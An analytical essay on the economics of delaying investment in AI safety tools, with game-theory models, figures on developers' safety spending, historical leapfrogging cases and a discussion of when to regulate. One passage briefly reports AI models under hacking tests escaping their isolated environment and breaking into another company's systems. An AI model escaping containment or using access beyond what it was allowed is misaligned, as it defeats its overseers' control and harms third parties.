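Developers may also delay investing so that they can learn from one another. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) analyses a game in which each player can make an investment of uncertain value. One player's investment does not change another's profit, but each player has some private information, and investing reveals that this information is favourable. Players therefore wait to see what the others do. Once there are many players, adding more increases the number who delay without speeding up investment.

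A simplified example, in which developers also see how a rival's attempt turned out, shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a new monitoring method has a 60 per cent chance of gaining a developer $10 million and a 40 per cent chance of losing it $10 million. Trying the method now is worth $2 million on average. A developer that has seen a rival's result will adopt the method only if it works, so its average gain is $6 million. If waiting half a year reduces either value by 10 per cent, waiting is as good as trying now when there is a 5.6 per cent chance that another developer tries the method in that half-year.

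With two developers, each therefore tries it with a probability of 5.6 per cent, and the chance that at least one does is 11 per cent. With five, these probabilities fall to 1.4 per cent and 7 per cent.

The waiting can end suddenly. In the example, the other developers all adopt the method at once after one success, or all decide against it after one failure. Chamley and Gale similarly found that in a large group, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. When players can react to one another almost immediately, the game ends quickly, but they may all give up on a good investment because a few held back.

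An advantage for whoever moves first can also make firms race instead of wait. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) models two firms, where the first to invest wins a larger market share and the second learns from the first one's experience. The firms try to preempt each other if the first mover's advantage is greater, and hold out if the second mover's is. Developers might therefore rush to adopt a safety measure if large customers began to demand it.

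If developers can cooperate, one of them can agree to go first. In *Strategic investment evaluation*, Kirpalani and Madsen (2023) studied two firms that each decide how much to investigate a project and when to invest. The firms' combined profits are highest when they behave differently, even though they start out identical. For a new safety method, this favours having one developer or a public institute run the trial and publish the result, while the others share the cost.

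### Protection that depends on other people's protection

A company can protect its own systems and still be harmed by someone else's mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this kind of risk, using airlines as its main example. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. Screening is therefore worth less to an airline when others don't do it. For a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two equilibria, one in which they all invest in protection and one in which none does.

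Suppose five AI developers have systems that connect to one another. Each has a 20 per cent chance a year of a serious direct attack, and each unprotected developer has a 10 per cent chance of passing an intruder on to each of the others. A break-in costs its victim $100 million, and a second one in the same year does no further damage. For $15 million a year, a developer can stop direct attacks and avoid passing intruders on, but it cannot stop intruders that arrive through other developers.

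This protection costs each developer $15 million. If the other four have it, buying it saves the fifth $20 million a year on average. If none of them has it, the fifth has a 34 per cent chance of a break-in through the others whatever it does, so its own protection saves only $13.1 million, which is less than it costs. All five may then go without, each expecting to lose $47.5 million a year, even though they would all be safe if they all bought it.

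Here too, waiting can give way to a rush to buy. If two of the five commit to buying protection, protection becomes worth $16.2 million a year to each of the other three, and they all buy it. Until they do, the first two each lose only about $0.4 million a year by going first. In *Modeling interdependent risks*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) use the term "minimum critical coalition" for the smallest group that can lead the rest to invest, and show that winning over this group is also the cheapest way to get everyone to invest.

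This works only where one developer's protection makes another's more worthwhile. A published test suite that protects everyone equally gives other developers less reason to build their own. Kunreuther and Heal also discuss remedies that make firms account for the risk they impose on others, including insurance, liability, fines, subsidies and third-party inspections. These can help in both cases.

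### Standards that everyone wants and nobody starts

A technical standard is worth little to a developer that follows it alone. Economists use the term excess inertia for a group's failure to adopt a better standard because each member waits for the others. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained it in their 1985 paper *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*. In their model, firms switch to a new standard if they all know that everyone prefers it. But when each firm knows only its own preferences, moderately keen firms wait for a very keen one to go first. If there is none, nobody switches, even though all of them would have been better off.

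Suppose two developers are considering a common format for reporting accidents. Each would gain $4 million if both used the format, but a developer that switched alone would lose $6 million. Adopting it first pays only if the other developer is more than 60 per cent likely to follow. The second to adopt it avoids that risk, so both may wait. The same difficulty helps explain why some internet security protocols were adopted slowly.

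When a very keen firm adopts a new standard first, the moderately keen ones follow. Even a firm that preferred the old standard may join them to avoid being left alone, so a group can also rush into a standard that some of its members didn't want.

Farrell and Saloner found that talking beforehand can remove the inertia among firms that want the same thing but make it worse among firms whose preferences differ. AI developers may be in the second group. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures in return, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both companies say they want a common standard of measurement, but Anthropic had proposed different measures two months before Pachocki's proposal.

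### When waiting stops the progress it relies on

A developer that waits for cheaper tools assumes that someone will make them cheaper. Companies will do some of this anyway, for commercial reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a system could also do safety research.

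Other improvements come only from building a safety tool, using it and correcting its faults. Suppose five developers each need their own copy of a tool that costs $20 million and would prevent $0.8 million of harm a year for each of them. At 5 per cent interest, that protection is worth $16 million to each developer, so the first to buy would lose $4 million. If building that first copy taught engineers enough to cut the price to $10 million, the other four would gain $6 million each, and the group would be $20 million better off. But each developer waits for another to buy first, so the price stays at $20 million.

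A more useful tool avoids a complete standstill, but progress may still be slow. Suppose the tool prevents $3 million of harm a year for each developer, and its price again falls only if developers buy it. If they all expect the price to halve every year, none of them buys and it does not fall, but if they all expect it to stay constant, they all buy at once and it falls quickly instead. At a price of $20 million, waiting and buying are equally good only if the price is falling at 10 per cent a year, since (0.05 + 0.10) × $20 million is $3 million. The required rate rises as the tool gets cheaper, reaching 25 per cent a year at $10 million. If developers understand this, just enough of them will buy to keep the price falling at these rates, and it will take about four and a half years to halve when it could have halved in one.

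Most safety tools probably depend on both kinds of progress. If half of a $20 million project is code whose price halves every year, and the other half is expert work that becomes cheaper only with practice, the total falls to $11.25 million after three years if nobody practises. A developer that applied the coding trend to the whole project would have expected to pay $2.5 million.

Economic models of adoption also differ on how people learn about a new technology. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the technology's risks as time passes, and should adopt it gradually. In one by Joshua Gans, people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours adopting it faster. Gan, who compares the two models, assumes that developers produce safety knowledge partly by devoting computing power to it. The more of that knowledge depends on deliberate work,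 the less a developer gains just by waiting.

### What developers spend

Few figures on safety spending are public, and they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. Gan notes that the estimate covers a single week and depends on best-effort labels. Anthropic manages its computing power as one pool and does not normally plan it by workload.

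Even a small share of computing can be worth a lot of money. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If two thirds of that went to research and development, and the week in July was typical, safety work used about $400 million worth of computing that quarter.

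OpenAI's best-known recent figure measures the added computing cost of monitoring some of its own systems, not how much of its research is about safety. Constantin reports that, according to the company, the monitoring system it introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI used a third measure, computing power, in its pledge of July 2023. Over four years, it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team responsible, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share.

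Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly. By You's estimate, OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year. At that rate, 20 per cent of what the company was using in mid-2023 would be less than 1 per cent of what it was using three years later. By contrast, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow with the budgets.

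Figures for money and staff are even harder to find. Epoch AI divides the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. For Anthropic, it could not separate staff costs from other expenses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. This may be consistent with 6 per cent of research computing, because "efforts" includes staff time and policy work, and some safety research needs little computing.

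There is also no agreed line between safety research and work that makes models more capable. A better method for making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. For limits on AI development, they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let a company relabel capability research as safety. An auditor who followed their rule could count a smaller share of a company's work as safety than the company does.

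Publications are no better as a measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of posts by OpenAI and Anthropic and of papers by Google DeepMind. It warns readers to discount the differences between the companies, because a company chooses what goes on its website's front page, while an index of papers includes much more. The number of titles also doesn't show what the work cost.

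We can't tell from these figures why a developer spends what it does. A developer that spends 6 per cent might be sensibly waiting for better tools, hoping that rivals will pay, or giving safety a low priority. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of spending over time. A developer that is waiting should already be paying for work with long lead times, and should spend more as tools become cheaper. One that hopes rivals will pay should spend generously on protecting its own systems but little on tools that others could copy, and should cut back when a rival publishes such a tool. One that gives safety a low priority should spend little on either kind of work.

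Testing these predictions would require several years of audited figures that separate shared tools from private ones. OpenAI's new monitoring shows that a developer will pay for private protection after a breach. This is consistent with both waiting for evidence of danger and neglecting the danger until it became obvious. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace. It may therefore think competition is one influence on them, but it does not single out the safety share or say which way that share would move.

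### Tools that developers do share

Developers do give some safety tools away. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program in which AI agents probe other models for bad behaviour. In September 2026 it published the methods behind its three new measures so that rivals could use them too. The measures cover AI's part in research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic's stated aim was to narrow the gap between what developers know and what the public knows (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

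The company also had a reason to want its rivals to use these methods. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, which would be hard to coordinate without comparable measurements across developers. Such a tool is worth more to its builder when others adopt it, so the builder has a reason to give it away. Reciprocity can also encourage sharing. Kaplan presented Anthropic's loss figures as a response in kind to OpenAI's.

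Publishing an existing tool also costs little. A developer that built a test suite for its own use has already paid for it, so sharing the suite later does not show that the developer built it as early as would have been best for everyone.

The prospect of a better reputation can lead a developer to build a shared safety tool sooner. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. If new customers and a better reputation double what a shared tool is worth to its builder, the delay in the five-developer example falls from 2.3 years to 1.3. Reputation is a weaker incentive when customers cannot tell a good safety tool from a poor one.

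AI companies provide some shared protection as a by-product of selling their models. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that security specialists used the company's Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that much of the internet runs on. Everyone who uses that software benefits once its maintainers fix the flaws, and the work also advertises Claude.

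Outside evaluators can apply skills they learn at one developer to their work at another. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. METR has also worked inside Anthropic. Each developer that admits such a group helps train evaluators its rivals can use, and gets a more credible assessment of its safety than it could produce itself.

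Developers share less when the information would help rivals build more capable models. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the November study to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidence of how AI speeds up AI research can help regulators prepare for faster progress, but it can also help competitors achieve it. A test for deception gives competitors less of an advantage, so developers have less reason to keep it secret.

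## Historical cases: latecomers who gained and protections that came late

Countries that come late to a technology can buy a mature version of it, often for a fraction of what the first users paid, and have less old equipment to replace. Economists call it leapfrogging when a country skips a generation of technology and adopts a later one directly, sometimes overtaking early adopters. In several of the best-known cases, the latecomer never chose to wait, so these cases are weaker evidence for waiting for better AI safety tools than they seem.

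### How an early lead can become a burden

In *Imperial Germany and the Industrial Revolution* (1915), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that German industry caught up with Britain's so quickly because it adopted Britain's modern methods without the outdated equipment and habits Britain had built up. His best-known example is the British coal wagon, much smaller than those used in Germany or the United States. Larger wagons would have cost less to run per ton, but Britain's sidings and unloading equipment suited the small ones. Collieries and coal merchants owned many of the wagons and railway companies owned the track, so a company that changed only its own part of the system would have gained little.

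Historians disagree about this example. Van Vleck, in *Delivering Coal by Road and Rail in Britain*, argued that small wagons saved on costly road delivery. Peter Scott disputed this in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999). If Van Vleck is right, Britain kept the small wagon because it still worked well, and old equipment alone is poor evidence that an early start has trapped a country with outdated technology.

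In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that countries that industrialize late follow a different path from early ones. A latecomer can borrow the newest techniques, but it often lacks the capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs they require. The further behind a country was, the more it relied on special institutions to supply these. Large banks financed much of Germany's industry, while in Russia the state led. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes how the state could make up for these shortages. A latecomer therefore saves the cost of developing a technology but may have to pay for the institutions needed to use it.

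Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, showed that a leading country can turn down a better technology even if every firm in it decides sensibly. Neither Veblen nor Gerschenkron had modeled this formally. In their model, two countries with equal workforces make food and manufactured goods. Output per worker in manufacturing, A, rises with the country's accumulated experience, K, but more and more slowly. Firms learn from everyone else in their country, so no firm owns the experience.

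If manufactured goods take a share μ of world spending, and μ is more than half, a country with a large lead in manufacturing has wages μ/(1 − μ) times as high as the other country's. Now a new technology appears. It would be better than the old one if people had equal experience of both, but nobody has any experience of it yet. Firms in the lagging country adopt it, and firms in the leading country do not, when

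(1 − μ)/μ < A₂(0)/A₁(K) < 1

where A₂(0) is the output per worker of the new technology at the start and A₁(K) is that of the leader's mature one.

Suppose manufactured goods take 60 per cent of spending, so wages in the leading country are 1.5 times as high as in the lagging country. The new technology starts out 80 per cent as productive as the old one. It would raise costs in the leading country by 25 per cent, so no firm there adopts it. In the lagging country, lower wages make goods made with it 17 per cent cheaper than the leader's. Firms there adopt it, gain experience and may eventually overtake the leader.

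Firms in the leading country could foresee all this and still not switch. Even a firm that expected every other firm to switch at once would earn more by keeping the old technology until the new one became cheaper. Every firm makes the same calculation, so none builds the experience that would make the new technology cheaper. Brezis and colleagues note that a well-informed government could make the country better off by giving firms a reason to adopt early.

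Their main example is the Netherlands, which led in shipping, banking and trade. In 1700 its income per person was about 50 per cent higher than Britain's. Dutch merchants showed little interest in cotton spinning, but the poorer English took it up, and by 1820 Britain was ahead by about 14 per cent. Another example was Japan, which they thought in 1993 might be overtaking the United States. Japan's income per person, adjusted for prices, never caught up.

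The mechanism also works only if the wage gap is large, the new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers but has much more room to improve, and experience with the old technology is of little use with the new one. Early safety work carries a similar penalty only if what a team learns from today's AI models is of little help with later ones.

### Mobile telephones in Africa

At the start of the 1990s, Africa had about 570 million people and 3.5 million telephone lines, or one for every 160 people. The communications scholar Heather Hudson reported that four villages in five had no telephone service, and that the poorest countries had fewer than one telephone for every 2,000 people.

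A company later known as Telecel launched Africa's first mobile network in 1987, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But the early operators mostly served wealthy customers, and their analogue networks could carry few calls. According to *African Telecommunication Indicators 2004* (2004), by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, mobile use boomed when governments licensed competing operators and the operators sold prepaid cards. In 1999 only two African countries had more mobile subscribers than fixed lines, but by the end of 2003, 43 did.

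Nigeria licensed three operators in 2001 and a fourth in 2002. Subscribers rose from 25,000 in 1999 to 3.1 million in 2003. In late 2002 the operators stopped selling new prepaid packages for about six months because strong demand had overloaded their networks. Soon after the fourth operator launched, two of its rivals cut their prices by about 20 per cent.

Most of these customers never had a landline. Between 2000 and 2005, 24 African countries added 72 million mobile subscribers but only 1.4 million fixed lines. Ghana and Nigeria, for example, almost skipped landlines (Our World in Data, *Many countries are “leapfrogging” landlines and going straight to mobile phones*). Across sub-Saharan Africa, mobile subscriptions rose from 2 per 100 people in 2000 to 89 in 2023 (Our World in Data, *Every global region has seen a steep rise in mobile phone subscriptions*).

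Few of these people had chosen to wait. In Nigeria, the state telephone company had never extended its service far beyond the cities. Meanwhile, richer customers elsewhere, especially in Europe, had paid to develop GSM, the digital standard that most African operators adopted. The operators still had to spend more than $5 billion on equipment between 2000 and early 2004, and governments collected over $4 billion in licence fees.

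Africans got a better and cheaper telephone than they could have had in 1970, but they spent decades unable to call a doctor or check a distant market price. Before 1987, they waited because the technology did not yet exist at an affordable price. Much of the delay after 1987 came from monopolies and from networks designed for the rich, and people gained less from that part of the wait.

### High-definition television

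NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, began research on high-definition television in 1964. Its system had 1,125 lines to a picture, about twice as many as ordinary television. To fit the signal into a satellite channel, NHK developed a compression method called MUSE, which sent the picture in analogue form. Regular test broadcasts began in 1989 and reached eight hours a day in November 1991. Early sets cost about 4 million yen, or $30,000.

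The United States started much later, in 1987, when its broadcasting regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set up an advisory committee on a new television standard. Broadcasters had asked for an inquiry partly because they feared losing unused television frequencies to two-way radio. Most engineers then expected an analogue standard, because a digital picture of that quality seemed to need far too much transmission capacity.

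In 1990 the FCC required high-definition broadcasts to fit into ordinary television channels and run alongside the existing service. That June the equipment maker General Instrument proposed an all-digital system, and other competitors followed. After laboratory tests, the committee dropped NHK's analogue entry in February 1993, and the remaining competitors combined their designs. The FCC adopted the digital standard in December 1996, and regular broadcasts began in November 1998.

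If the FCC had chosen a standard in 1989, it would almost certainly have picked an analogue one. The delay had option value, and the FCC used the time to run a contest with demanding rules. Companies paid to build prototypes and engineers compared the results, which helped produce the information that made the delay worthwhile. A safety agency could similarly postpone a binding technical standard while it pays for trials of competing designs.

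Japan found it hard to change course. In February 1994 a senior official said the country should move to digital television, but withdrew the remark a day later after manufacturers protested. Europe had also backed a partly analogue system, HD-MAC, and abandoned it in 1993 before most households had bought equipment for it.

Even so, Japan lost fairly little. It began digital high-definition broadcasting by satellite in December 2000, only two years after the United States, and ended its analogue service in 2007. Its companies had spent years learning to make high-definition cameras and screens, which they could also sell for digital systems. The buyers of the first sets lost most, because they had paid a very high price for a service that was later discontinued. American viewers waited about seven years longer than the first Japanese viewers for sharper pictures, which is a much smaller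 harm than an accident.

### India's emission standards

India bases its vehicle exhaust limits on Europe's but adopts them later. Its fourth standard, Bharat Stage IV, took effect in some large cities in 2010 but applied nationwide only from April 2017, 12 years after the European equivalent. An official committee had proposed Stage V for 2020 and Stage VI for 2024. In January 2016 the government announced that it would skip Stage V and require Stage VI from 1 April 2020.

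India therefore adopted the stricter standard in the year the committee had planned for the weaker one, so the jump did not lengthen the wait. Its lag behind Europe fell from 12 years to about five and a half. For diesel cars, the new limits were lower than those under Stage IV by 82 per cent for particles and 68 per cent for nitrogen oxides. Skipping a stage also spared manufacturers the cost of redesigning and certifying their vehicles twice.

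European regulation had already created a market for the particle filters and catalysts that Indian manufacturers needed. Indian buyers still paid more for each vehicle, and manufacturers had to adapt the equipment to slower traffic, smaller cars and millions of motorcycles. Manufacturers could not have made the change alone, because the new equipment needed fuel with no more than 10 parts per million of sulphur, down from 50. Refiners spent roughly 300 billion rupees, or more than $4 billion, to produce it.

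A firm date coordinated the two industries. In 2017 India's Supreme Court stopped the sale of new Stage III vehicles, which left manufacturers with more than 800,000 in stock. In 2018 it ruled that nobody could sell a new Stage IV vehicle after March 2020. Manufacturers had called the schedule very difficult, but they now had good reason to believe the deadline would hold.

The earlier delays also did harm in another way. Indians were buying more than 20 million new vehicles a year, mostly motorcycles and scooters, and many of those sold under the old standards will stay on the road for 10 or 15 years. Dirty air kills people long before the last old engine is replaced. The people breathing it had little say in the government's decision to move slowly.

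### Secure internet protocols

Mobile telephones and exhaust filters improved greatly before latecomers adopted them. Internet security is a less favourable case. One protection was available for years, but most of those who needed it did not use it.

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. An attacker who forges an answer can send a bank's customers to a fake site. DNSSEC prevents this with digital signatures, which let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the first version in January 1997 and a revision in 1999. The revision proved unworkable for very large collections of names such as .com, so engineers rewrote it in 2005. Those who had waited until then to adopt DNSSEC avoided some wasted work.

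Further delay had fewer advantages. In July 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky revealed a way to forge DNS answers within seconds. Operators quickly installed a cheap partial remedy that made forgery harder but still possible. Signatures reached the DNS root in July 2010 and .com in March 2011. By the mid-2020s, about a third of internet users relied on services that check signatures, but only about one .com name in twenty was signed.

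A DNSSEC signature is of little use if nobody checks it, and checking achieves little if few names are signed. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. A mistake in the signatures can also make a website unreachable, so the owner takes on an immediate risk to protect against a rare attack. Some owners had less need of DNSSEC because the encryption on most websites now gives users another way to detect a fake.

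RPKI (Resource Public Key Infrastructure) protects the routes that data takes between networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and for a long time the neighbours accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company tried to block YouTube within the country but mistakenly announced to networks worldwide that it was the route to the site. YouTube was unavailable to most users for about two hours. Since 2011 the organisations that hand out internet addresses have offered RPKI certificates, which let an owner state which network may announce its addresses.

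For years many networks had no such certificates, and few rejected announcements that contradicted them. In April 2018 attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS service and stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. In February 2019 the American carrier AT&T began rejecting announcements that conflicted with the certificates, and several of the world's largest carriers did the same over the next two years. By May 2024, valid certificates covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and more widely used of the internet's two address systems.

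RPKI spread further than DNSSEC because a few companies could make it more valuable for everyone else. When a large carrier rejects false routes, it protects all the smaller networks that reach the internet through it and gives address owners more reason to register. These carriers resemble Heal and Kunreuther's minimum critical coalition. DNSSEC had no equally strong group among individual website owners. In both cases, most of those who delayed were avoiding work and risk, and the protocol improved little while they waited.

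### German solar power

Germany, by contrast, bought solar panels early. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 guaranteed owners of new panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, far more than the electricity was worth. In 2004 the rate for small rooftop systems rose to 57.4 cents. Electricity customers paid the difference through their bills.

In Germany, a roof with 5 kilowatts of panels produces about 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year. At the 2004 rate, its owner would receive about €2,600 a year, or €52,000 over 20 years. In auctions in 2024, developers of large German solar plants accepted about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Part of the gap exists because a large plant costs less per kilowatt-hour than a small roof, but most of it comes from the fall in equipment prices since 2004.

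Germany had about 0.1 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2000 and 18 gigawatts at the end of 2010. This demand encouraged manufacturers, increasingly in China, to build large factories and improve their methods. The United States had already paid for much of the original research, and Japan had subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. Chinese companies bought production machinery from Germany and later drove many German panel makers out of business with their low prices. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

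Later buyers of solar panels benefited from lower prices without having paid to bring them down. In May 2017 companies bidding to build a solar park at Bhadla, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, offered electricity for 2.44 rupees per kilowatt-hour, less than 4 US cents. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 alone, almost as much as Germany had installed by the end of 2010. Many of the buyers were households and businesses trying to escape high electricity prices and power cuts.

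As Grubb warned in the climate dispute of the 1990s, solar power might have stayed expensive much longer if every country had waited for it to become cheap. German customers paid for progress that mostly benefited other countries, so a government that counted only its own country's gains might have waited. German voters and politicians also wanted to replace nuclear power and build a new industry, which helps explain why Germany went first.

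### Where skipping a stage failed

Africa's success with mobile telephones did not carry over to the internet. In 2024, 38 per cent of people in the region were online, compared with 68 per cent worldwide, according to ITU's *State of digital development and trends in the Africa region* (2025). Mobile internet networks covered 86 per cent of the population, so more than three quarters of those who were offline lived within range of a signal.

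Price is one reason. The cheapest mobile data plan typically cost 3.9 per cent of average income, about twice the United Nations target. Fixed broadband cost 13.4 per cent, and fewer than one person in a hundred had a subscription. A country that skipped copper telephone lines also has fewer cables and ducts to upgrade, and only 30 per cent of Africans lived within 10 kilometres of a connection point on a fibre-optic network. Semafor's *Sub-Saharan Africa’s 5G rollout stumbles* (2025) reports that only 1.2 per cent of the region's internet users were on 5G in 2024, and that more than half of mobile connections still used 3G, a technology from around 2000.

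Leapfrogging can also fail when the newer technology supplies too little power. In 2014 Greenpeace built a solar grid for Dharnai, a village in the Indian state of Bihar that had been without mains electricity for about 30 years. The solar grid could run lamps, fans and phone chargers, but not many refrigerators or other heavy appliances. Some villagers demanded "real electricity". The state soon connected Dharnai to the main grid, where power was cheaper, and the solar system fell into disuse.

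In Peru the missing element was teaching, because few teachers had learned how to use the new laptops in lessons. The government had bought more than 800,000 low-cost laptops for schoolchildren, many of them in poor rural areas where schools had few books and almost no internet access. Researchers randomly chose which of 319 rural schools would receive the laptops first and compared them with the rest. After about 15 months, they found no improvement in mathematics or reading.

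Rules can matter as much as equipment. Kenya's central bank let the phone company Safaricom launch the mobile payment service M-Pesa in 2007, and within a few years most adults in the country used it. Nigeria also had plenty of mobile phones, but its central bank wanted banks to lead and did not let phone companies run such services until the rules changed in 2018. Mobile payments spread far more slowly there.

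In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) describe similar obstacles in a general model of countries behind the technological frontier. These countries can adopt new techniques quickly, but weak education, poor management, distorted institutions and technologies designed for other conditions may hold them back. Latecomers pay less for a technology, but that does not remove these obstacles, and waiting longer may not either.

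### Conditions that recur

The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Who waited, and by choice? | Cost of the wait | Who paid for progress | What the latecomer needed | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile telephones | African households, mostly not by choice | Decades with few telephones | Customers in richer countries | Radio masts, licences, a way for poor customers to pay | Competition and prepaid cards |
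| High-definition television | The United States, partly by choice | About seven years of poorer pictures | NHK, then companies in the US contest | Engineers, prototypes, test laboratories | A digital design and an FCC decision |
| Vehicle emissions | India's government, by choice | Illness and early deaths | European buyers and suppliers | Clean fuel, adapted engines | A fixed date that courts enforced |
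| Internet protocols | Network and website owners, by choice | Forged addresses, diverted traffic | Volunteers, companies and public funders | Trained operators, partners who also checked | Large carriers for RPKI; DNSSEC is still incomplete |
| Solar power | Most countries, some because they were poor | More emissions | Subsidised buyers, especially in Germany | Electricity grids or batteries, installers, loans | Lower prices |

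The latecomers gained most where progress did not depend on their own purchases. Engineers kept improving mobile telephones while Nigeria was absent from the market in 1995, because Europeans were buying them. Internet protocols still lacked much of the adoption they needed, and each network that held back made the protection less useful to others. A safety team can likewise expect coding agents to improve without its purchases, but a shared format for reporting accidents is less useful to others if the team doesn't adopt it.

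A leap also worked better when the latecomer could buy something others had already tested at full scale. India adopted equipment that millions of European cars were using, and African operators adopted a proven network standard. No developer will have this advantage with the first safeguards for AI more capable than any before it, though smaller developers that reach the same capability later may be able to copy those safeguards.

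In every successful case, someone also had to put in place what the technology depended on. India's refineries needed years to start making cleaner fuel, and mobile operators had to build masts before they could sell calls. AI safety similarly depends on trained evaluators and secure facilities.

Solar power was the only case in which falling prices alone ended the delay, and even there many countries needed new rules to connect panels to the grid. In the other cases, the delay ended when an authority set a date, a regulator admitted competitors or a few large companies moved together. Kaminsky's discovery and the thefts that exploited weak routing security pushed people to act, but they usually adopted the easiest remedy first and the thorough one years later. A developer that plans to strengthen its protection after a first incident could do the same.

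### Why the cases make waiting look safer than it is

The harm in these cases mostly built up gradually. A country that went without telephones for a year lost their benefits for that year, but could still get them the next. Some of the harm was permanent, such as deaths from air pollution, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. But societies could still correct their mistakes, which might not be possible after a catastrophe from advanced AI.

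People also remember the waits that turned out well. If an electricity company had put off building ordinary power stations in the 1970s to wait for fusion power, it would have had nothing to sell. No company did this, so there is no famous case to study. Suppose half of all decisions to wait turn out well, and writers are nine times as likely to describe a success as a failure. Nine out of ten published cases would then be successes, even though waiting worked only half the time. The five cases here are not a random sample, so readers cannot infer from them how often delay works.

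It is also unknown what would have happened if these countries had acted earlier. Nigeria might have gained from a better landline network in the 1980s even if mobile phones later replaced it, because the exchanges, cables and engineers would have remained useful. If the United States had adopted analogue high-definition television in 1989, it might have moved to digital a few years later, as Japan did, at a bearable cost.

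The biggest difference is the timescale. RPKI took about 13 years to cover half of the routes it was designed to protect. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, did not exist 13 years ago. If an AI safeguard spread as slowly, and the hazard rate for a catastrophe without it were 0.05 a year, the chance of a catastrophe before the safeguard was half adopted would be 48 per cent.

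## Whether governments should wait before regulating

A government that sets AI rules this year has to guess which dangers will matter. If it waits, it can write better-informed rules, but companies will meanwhile install systems that regulators may later find hard to change. India had a similar problem with exhaust limits, because millions of vehicles bought under the old standards stayed on the road after the new standards took effect.

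### The option to legislate later

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies real options theory to AI bills. The essay, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responds to people who worry that technology is outrunning the law. Rinehart argues that regulators can act now or keep the power to act later, when they know more, so a new law's benefits must outweigh the lost flexibility as well as the immediate costs.

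Rinehart adds that the public has some protection in the meantime. The US federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that relate to AI, and its agencies can protect consumers and recall dangerous products. While governments wait, companies cannot plan around rules they have not seen. But Rinehart thinks a poorly designed state law, passed in a hurry to give them certainty, could be worse than none.

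Technology has overtaken several early rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) mentions the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made manufacturers of digital audio recorders limit copying and pay royalties. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later DeepSeek released R1, whose underlying model had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run.

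That figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Even so, fixed limits soon become outdated. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, developers could match a $100 million model from mid-2024 for less than $3 million two years later. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer.

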